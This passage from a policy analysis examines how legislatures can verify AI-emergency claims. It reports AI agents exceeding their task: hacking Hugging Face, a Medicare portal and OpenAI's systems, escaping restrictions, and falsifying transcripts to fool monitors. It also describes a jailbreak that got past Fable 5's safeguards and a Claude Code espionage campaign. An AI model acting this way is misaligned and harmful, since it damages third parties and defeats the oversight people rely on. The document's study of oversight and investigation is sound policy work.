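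The sponsors' announcement reflects how little was known. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol "went rogue" and hacked its way into Hugging Face. It does not mention the second model, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. Later figures show that GPT-5.6 Sol was behind about one in twenty of the agents. The omission matters because GPT-5.6 Sol was on public sale while the main model was an internal prototype, and the two might fall under different parts of the bill.

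Even after the August reports, members could not tell how unusual the incident was. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who later became a cosponsor, told the reporters he believed it was unprecedented. "But I can't know for sure," he added, because developers did not have to report such incidents.

### The outside inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research read the agents' original records, which no member of Congress could do. OpenAI gave them the messages the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The researchers also questioned nine OpenAI employees. They took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

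The investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July, but they spent six in total because OpenAI invited them back twice in August when they asked for clearer or more complete data. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and they received the larger set only on the third. According to The Indian Express, Cotra said that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they did not learn how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. If the inquiry had ended after two days, its report would probably have omitted some of its main findings or got them wrong.

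OpenAI also set the inquiry's scope. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. They could not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how OpenAI had investigated and what it planned to fix. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, one of the two groups involved, said the inquiry had covered a small part of what happened, and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was.

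Under the agreement, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the inquiry. It cut some background on how the main model was trained, and allowed the researchers to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their findings, but their work depends on the goodwill of the companies they study.

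Some of the evidence was false. The agents had developed ways to make a transcript show an action they had not taken in place of the one they had, and the researchers found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. Every case they found was a small, obvious test of the technique. In the cases they examined, the agents were trying to fool the scoring software, not human investigators. The researchers looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out.

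The records were also far too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous". The researchers checked what they could by hand, but say they might not have noticed if the model had misled them on purpose.

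These limits affect some findings more than others. The number of agents and the dates of the attack are based on many messages and transcripts, so small-scale falsification would hardly change them. The finding about motive is less secure because it relies on agents' written reasoning and on an AI model's selection from it. OpenAI is the only public source for the warnings of May and June, but admitting to them embarrasses the company, which had little reason to invent them.

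OpenAI said its collaboration with the researchers set "an important precedent for the industry". That is fair, since no law required it to give them access. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, replied that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers have secrets to protect, so AI companies could give access too.

### What the bill would do

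The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as posted on Lieu's website, would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. It would apply to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would exempt those who provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

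Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, or shut it down completely. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill defines such an incident as any of four things, if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

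- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

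Only the second of these requires harm, so an AI system hiding a harmless action from a monitor could count as a covered incident.

The secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would decide whether a covered incident had occurred. The secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. If an incident had occurred, the secretary could order any action "proportionate" to it, up to a complete shutdown.

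The bill sets no standard of proof for this decision. The secretary could subpoena documents and witnesses but would not have to do so first, and nobody outside the executive would need to confirm the facts. In practice, the first evidence would usually be the company's own report. After an order, officials would have to check that the company had obeyed it, which is different from checking whether the incident happened as described. The secretary would also have to send Congress a report on the decision, the actions ordered and the company concerned, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require it to include the underlying evidence. Non-public information from companies would be exempt from freedom of information laws.

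Companies that broke the rules could face civil penalties of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the section on emergency orders. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and a request left unanswered would count as refused. A company that ignored the order during those five days could owe up to $100 million. A company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review an order, but the bill does not specify whether the court could suspend the order during its review.

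### Would it have covered the incident?

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, and suggests that either fact might put such an incident outside the bill's scope. The bill's text supports the first point more than the second.

The exclusion for testing is a serious gap. The agents were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI could argue that everything they did was part of it. The secretary could answer that Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test, and that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. A court could reasonably decide either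 way. The exclusion also appears in the definition of a loss of control, the category that otherwise fits the incident best.

The bill might cover the agents' conduct in May more easily than the attack in July, because the May conduct took place in training runs, which may not count as testing. An agent that got onto the internet against its developer's restrictions could therefore meet the bill's definition of a loss of control, even though it had harmed nobody.

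The main model's unreleased status matters less, because the bill defines a covered system by the cost of its computing and does not require that the public have access to it. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would probably meet the cost test if Sol does. The definition of a covered company is harder to apply, because the company must offer "such technology" to others and earn money from it. On a strict reading, OpenAI would be covered for the models it sells but not for its prototypes. On a looser reading, selling one covered system would bring the whole company under the law. Even the strict reading would include the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, unless the exclusion for testing applied.

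The agency could not easily close the gap later. The bill's text lets it revise the definitions of a covered company and a covered system, but not of a covered incident, although Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) says that the agency would determine which security incidents the bill covers. Congress would have to amend the exclusion.

The date in the text's footer, 13 July, may explain the mismatch. That was the last day of the attack, three days before Hugging Face's notice and a week before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. The sponsors therefore had this draft ready before they could have heard of the attack, much as Johnson's officials had drafted a resolution before the Gulf of Tonkin incident. The Hugging Face incident may have affected when the sponsors introduced the bill and how they argued for it, but it did not prompt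 them to write it.

### The case for the bill and the case against

Lieu argued that AI systems were moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that powerful ones could "resist human intervention". According to his office, no law required developers to keep a working way to stop their systems. Moran said that AI would and should keep advancing, but that people had to keep the ability to control it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for acting before a crisis forced them to.

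The sponsors' second example came from June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against two models from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around one model's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Lieu's office called this an awkward use of an export law. This example is the sponsors' better argument because it shows officials using a power that Congress had designed for something else.

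But the bill doesn't clearly cover that case either. The secretary could issue an order only after deciding that a covered incident "has occurred", and the list of covered incidents doesn't include the discovery that people could misuse a model. Lieu's office said the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", but judging by the text as introduced, that is doubtful for the OpenAI incident and probably wrong for the Anthropic one.

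An opponent could object that the bill overreacts to one event. No deaths were reported, Hugging Face ended the attack itself, and OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected. A week later, OpenAI said its review had found nothing else as serious. Yet the bill would give the executive a permanent power to shut down commercial systems that many people rely on, even over incidents that harmed no one.

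The objection is weaker against the bill as a whole than against its emergency power. The sponsors had drafted the bill before the attack, and Anthropic and Meta have since reported smaller incidents with their own agents, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Requiring a developer to be able to turn off its own system is a modest demand. The low threshold for an emergency order is harder to defend, particularly when the company must obey before anyone independent has reviewed the evidence.

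A shutdown order also may not have helped in July. OpenAI did not discover the attack until a week after it ended, so neither the company nor the government would have known in time that a shutdown was needed. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July without an order. The bill's requirement to verify a shutdown might have been more useful. By 23 July staff had reported that everything running on the research model and its close relatives was off, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still running.

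### Where the bill stands

Congress did not pass the shutdown bill. By late October it had 12 cosponsors, ten Democrats and two Republicans, and neither chamber had held a recorded vote on it, according to PRIA's legislation-tracking page *AI Kill Switch Act*. On 26 November Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it between the midterm elections and the start of the new Congress in January.

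If that does not happen, the bill will die and someone will have to reintroduce it, perhaps with better prospects. Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House Democrats have also elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in their leadership. Trump could still veto a bill, and he said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. But *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes AI as one of the few subjects on which the parties might agree.

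## Does an AI emergency repeat the problem of Tonkin and Iraq?

It does in part, because legislators would again have to judge evidence that somebody else holds, as they did in 1964 and 2002. In an AI emergency the executive might be in the same position, since the original records belong to the developer. But unlike a president asking for a war, who wants the danger to look large, a developer often wants its failure to look small. Congress also didn't rush to act on anyone's account in 2026. The nearest parallel so far came that June, when the Commerce Department ordered restrictions on two Anthropic models without any vote in Congress, about a day after a warning from Amazon. Members of Congress spent the summer asking why.

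### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one system that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners for defensive work, and added strong safeguards to Fable 5 so that it could be offered to the public. Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards.

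Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it on 11 June in a call with White House officials about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its reasons for going to the government remain unclear.

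On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export licence. The restriction applied to every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had cut off all its users because it could not tell which of them were foreign.

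Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which was based on a copy of the letter. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Both descriptions can be accurate, since Lutnick could name a danger without showing why he thought it likely. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said they had never raised the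 suspicion with the company.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. Perhaps officials asked repeatedly without explaining much.

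The published evidence suggests that the jailbreak was minor, but much of it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic named could do the same. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her, and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026) puts the number at more than 100. It is not clear how many of them had read what Amazon found.

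In its first account, a statement of 12 June, Anthropic said it had seen the technique used to identify a few known, minor flaws, and left out the exploit code. The omission probably matters little if weaker models could write the same code, but readers had to wait eighteen days to learn of it.

### What Congress was shown

The government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out soon afterwards. Four days after the order, Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who chairs the Senate's armed services subcommittee on cybersecurity, had not been briefed on the reasons for it. He said he would withhold judgment until he heard "the rest of the story", according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026). Angus King, an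 independent from Maine, had not seen a full justification either. He was sceptical because the administration was openly hostile to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. In the letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for the factual basis of the order, the technical evaluations behind it and the names of the bodies that prepared them. They also asked whether other models on public sale could do the same things. They requested a reply by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the shutdown bill five weeks later. Very few members of Congress asked for evidence this specific before the Tonkin vote.

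The department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). He didn't say whether the original fear had been justified. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, so officials could claim their order had achieved something even if the danger had been small.

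In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed models. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

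Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with what happened before the release. Anthropic says that the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved it. If so, officials had their own evidence about the model and were content with it until Amazon called. They may well have evaluated Amazon's report before acting, but they had only about a day to do so. Members heard that an evaluation existed, but according to S&P Global, Kessler did not describe any test of the jailbreak itself.

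On 4 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask which officials assess models and what standards they use. They complained that the department and Anthropic had settled the matter "outside of public view" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). As vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Warner belongs to the Gang of Eight. He may have known more than he could write, but he was still asking basic questions seven weeks after the order.

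Nobody had asked Congress to vote on this. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets his department control emerging technologies, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Congress had delegated that power in advance, much as it had given Eisenhower discretion over Formosa. The executive decided for itself whether the facts called for using it.

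### Anthropic's espionage report

Seven months earlier, in November 2025, Anthropic had itself raised an alarm. It reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had got the model to help by presenting the attacks as defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

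Several security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont in Britain, objected that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. Companies that report an attack usually publish "indicators of compromise", such as the internet addresses and malicious files the attackers used, so that others can search their own networks for them. Anthropic published none and did not name the targets. Other researchers doubted that the attackers could have got so much independent work out of a model that often made mistakes for other users.

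Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold details, since they might have exposed the victims. It also admitted that its safeguards had failed and that the model had sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. But a story about an AI model that can run most of a spying operation also advertises the model and supports the regulation that Anthropic has long called for. Without the indicators, readers could not check the company's figure of 80 to 90 per cent.

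At least one senator did. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded on social media that AI would destroy the country unless Congress made regulating it an immediate priority. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, told him that people who wanted regulation for their own commercial benefit were manipulating him. Meta gave away its models and stood to lose from such rules, so Murphy was hearing from interested parties on both sides. The House Homeland Security Committee invited Amodei to testify, but Congress did not hurry to legislate.

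### The Medicare disclosure

Australia's government had the opposite problem when OpenAI was late to tell it about a breach. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of earlier runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach.

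It did so by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard of it only nine days after it was sent, so officials were responsible for part of the delay. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told the public in late September.

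OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or passwords. It also disclosed that the agent had read parts of the server's internal program files and created a small test file there. Services Australia could examine its own server, but only OpenAI had the record of what the agent had tried to do. The executive had learned of the breach from OpenAI, and officials worried that the company would announce it before the government was ready.

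Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without its email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Asked why OpenAI had not gone to ministers, he said staff had seen it as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). These explanations are plausible, but waiting also spared OpenAI a good deal of embarrassment, and MPs had no way to tell whether it had waited out of caution or reluctance.

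Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches in Australia. This may be true, but the committee could not check it.

### Five points of comparison

The table sets these cases beside the two wars and the attack on Hugging Face.

| Case | Who held the evidence | The teller's interest | Who else saw it | Time before the decision | Could it be undone? |
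|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonkin, 1964 | The Navy and the NSA | To win support for force | Only the enemy | Two days | No |
| Iraq, 2002 | US intelligence agencies | To win support for war | UN inspectors, but after the vote | About a month | No |
| Espionage report, 2025 | Anthropic | Mixed | Unnamed targets | No decision sought | Does not apply |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Amazon, Anthropic and the government | Executive: to justify the order. Anthropic: to play down the danger | A few outsiders who read Amazon's report | About a day | Largely, after 18 days |
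| Medicare, June 2026 | OpenAI | To play down the breach | Nobody noticed | No decision sought | Does not apply |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI: to play down the attack | The victim | No decision sought | Does not apply |

An AI emergency would most resemble Tonkin and Iraq in the legislature's access to evidence. In 1964 the decisive papers were at least in government files, and a determined committee eventually got many of them. A developer's transcripts are private property and can be too numerous for anyone to read. OpenAI said in October that it was using about 7,000 specialised processors to search some 50,000 terabytes of records for incidents. An executive that had to act within days would have to rely on the company's summary, and the legislature would have to rely on the executive's summary of the company's.

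Legislators can now hear from an AI developer without going through the executive, whereas in 1964 no destroyer captain could brief senators on his own initiative. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a House committee's staff a classified briefing about their models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Such a briefing doesn't let legislators see the developer's records, though, and the developer chooses what to present.

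The comparison is much weaker when it comes to the interests of those describing the crisis. OpenAI had good reason to understate the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face, and its first accounts of the latter made it look smaller than it was. Legislators who had learned from Iraq to discount alarming claims would have misjudged both cases. Anthropic's motives were mixed in November 2025 and favoured reassurance the following June. The executive has not been consistent either. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts that the White House issued an order ruling out mandatory licensing of AI models, and that within days the Commerce Department imposed a licence on two of them. In the cheap-talk model, parliament could correct for the minister's bias because it knew the direction of that bias, but with AI, members may have to work out the direction each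 time.

Some AI cases also differ because there are other witnesses. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI did, but Services Australia noticed nothing. A bank or hospital that lost its systems would know at once, though it might not know that an AI agent was the cause or who was running it. When the danger is something a model can do but hasn't yet done, there is no victim to report it. In June outsiders could have tried Amazon's technique on Fable 5 themselves, but the order ended their access within hours, and they could then test only weaker models.

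Another difficulty is that people can agree on what happened in an AI incident but not on how serious it was. This barely arose in the Gulf of Tonkin, where the question was whether boats had attacked. Officials and Anthropic agreed that Amazon had got past a safeguard but disagreed about whether that was serious. The industry has no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, as Anthropic acknowledged when it proposed one. A legislator could have read Amazon's entire report and still not known whether it described an emergency. Iraq's aluminium tubes posed a similar problem in 2002, but by then the government had centrifuge experts who could say what the tubes were good for.

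AI can force officials to decide faster than either war did. They took about a day to decide on Fable 5, and might have less time if a model were copying itself or attacking a power grid. Few of these decisions would be as hard to reverse as an invasion. Anthropic's customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, although by then foreign politicians were arguing that their countries should stop relying on American AI. Acting on weak evidence is more reasonable when the order can be reversed, provided that someone reviews it soon afterwards. If the danger is real and large, failing to act might be the irreversible mistake, and a future president would surely argue this. Eisenhower made much the same argument for acting before an attack on Formosa.

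### A slow Congress

Congress responded to the Fable 5 order and the attack on Hugging Face far more slowly than it acted in August 1964. It passed no emergency AI law in the months after either event. Members wrote letters, held hearings and asked for briefings. At the July hearing Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the export control bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

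But the AI case tested Congress differently from Tonkin and Iraq. Johnson and George W. Bush both pressed Congress for a resolution, whereas no president asked for AI powers in 2026. According to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026), Kessler told members that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected more rules on releasing models and called the June order a step towards common standards. Nobody had died in the AI case, either. Congress authorised force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and little about its behaviour in the summer before them would have suggested that it could move so fast.

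Congress's delay also did not protect Anthropic's customers from a hasty judgment, because the executive made that judgment under an existing law. The five senators concluded that Congress should write a proper framework for such decisions. If Congress keeps waiting, officials will have to use whatever older power seems to fit, as they did in June. If a serious incident comes first, members may have to write the framework in a week, based on an account they have had no time to test.

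### When the executive and the developer agree

Congress knew what it did about Fable 5 largely because the executive and the developer disagreed. Anthropic published the time the letter arrived, disputed the evidence and tested Amazon's findings on other models. It would have had no reason to do any of this if it had agreed with Lutnick.

Suppose a developer reports an attack, a president cites it when asking for power to take control of data centres or shut down AI services, and the developer's chief executive testifies that the danger is real. The developer might be sincere. It might also expect government contracts, relief from lawsuits or rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Or it might be afraid to contradict the president in public. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they don't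 follow the administration's voluntary process. A person familiar with the June order told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" after it.

The developer's support would then be weaker evidence than it seems. In the earlier invented example, 70 of the executive's 85 reports of a threat were true, so the probability that a given report was true was 0.82. Suppose a developer now comments on each report.

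| The developer | Real threats it confirms, of 70 | False reports it confirms, of 15 | Belief after it confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats whatever the executive claims | 70 | 15 | 0.82 |
| Judges independently, but is often fooled | 70 | 7 | 0.91 |
| Would rather deny there is a problem | 35 | 1 | 0.97 |

If a developer always agrees with the executive, its agreement is no evidence of a threat, however expert its witnesses are. An admission is most convincing when it comes from a company that wanted to deny the problem, but that company's denials are weak evidence. It would deny 35 real threats and 14 false ones, so the probability that the threat is real after a denial is still 0.71, not far below where the legislature started. On these figures, members were right not to take Anthropic's word in June that the jailbreak was minor. Its tests on other models were better evidence, because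 anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them.

Two witnesses who agree can also share one source, as McNamara and Sharp did when they relied on the NSA's mistranslation. A president, a cabinet secretary and a developer could likewise agree while all relying on the same developer logs. They might also have no motive to check those logs, just as the Kuwaiti government and the White House had no motive to check the incubator story.

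Closer cooperation between the government and Anthropic could make this better or worse. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. CAISI's researchers could then assess the models themselves, which would make the executive less dependent on what the developer tells it. None of those promises gave Congress access to the results. Members learned most of what they knew in June from the public disagreement between officials and the company, and they could lose that source if the two sides come to share the same tests and an interest in keeping relations calm.

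## How could a legislature check the account before it votes?

A legislature cannot rely on officials and developers to disagree in public, but it could arrange more dependable sources of information. It could require developers to report incidents, send investigators to read the original records, employ its own experts, and protect people who disagree with the official account. It could also grant powers that soon expire. It would have to set up most of this before a crisis, because the week before a vote is too late to create an inspectorate.

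### Compulsory incident reports

The makers of the most capable AI models already have some duty to tell a government about serious failures. The table compares three laws with the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in July 2026.

| | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the legislature receives | Status |
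|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027; officials may also pass on individual reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report from that office | In force from January 2027 |
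| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office | Nothing automatic | Duty began in August 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Commerce Department; law enforcement in the urgent cases | Yearly anonymised totals from 2028 | Not passed |

None of the four automatically sends individual reports to legislators. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would send reports to a new under secretary of commerce, who would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports, but Congress could not. An attorney general might therefore read about an incident within days, while senators who had to vote on it would need to request or subpoena the report.

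How a law defines an incident matters as much as its deadline for reporting one. In California, a developer's loss of control over a model is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. The attack on Hugging Face did neither, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fitted another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increased the risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require death or injury for a loss of control to be reportable. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so a report would have been due by 23 July. If the company had treated the takeover that its staff found on 5 July as a loss of control, it would have had to report that by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the 72 hours start only when a developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and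 OpenAI's leaders say they did not understand the early signs.

A quick report is also likely to be incomplete, as OpenAI's first post was. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, so that investigators can ask for them later. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer amend its incident report. The Act's ban on misleading statements covers only the reports that developers publish when they release a model, but a developer that lied in an incident report could still face prosecution under the general law against lying to federal agencies.

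By early September, the FRONTIER Act had seen no action beyond its referral to committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and neither had a narrower Republican bill from June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own reporting duties, and its targets include the California and New York laws. Trahan has since revised part of this plan, and her outline of 19 November would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast.

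Compulsory reporting would not have helped in 1964 unless Congress had received the reports. Captain Herrick reported his doubts promptly, but only to the executive. In 2002 there was no incident to report, because the case for war rested on years of accumulated judgments about Iraq.

### Investigators with access to the original records

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that outsiders should lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations into the most serious incidents. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports, the investigators would establish which models took part, what safeguards were running, and whether the agents colluded or tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the cause, for example by tracing the behaviour to particular training runs. To do this work, they would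 need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

METR's inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this because the company limited its scope and its access to records, and members of Congress got even less. House members asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August and received only some of them a week later, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained to the company that "six days of supervised access is not public release". An earlier letter from members, published by Casar's office, had called for hearings and a full investigation. Committees can subpoena records, but House Democrats were in the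 minority until January and could only request them.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation in September. He objected that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote separately to ask what restrictions the company had placed on the independent investigators, TechSpot reported. Hawley said he had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a hearing on 30 September but Altman had declined, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026).

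METR's president, Chris Painter, did attend, and he told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He urged the government and companies to publish more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and what has gone wrong (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He also warned that agents often work too fast, and do too much, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. Publishing more would help, but companies would still choose what to publish.

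Air crash investigation is a tougher model. After an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board takes charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders. The board is independent of the department that regulates airlines, and it can issue subpoenas. It lets the airline and the manufacturer help gather facts, because they know the aircraft best, but it does the analysis without them. Lawyers cannot use its final report as evidence in a suit for damages, so companies have less reason to fight over its conclusions. Under international rules, investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have called for a federal agency to investigate AI companies, according to Common Dreams.

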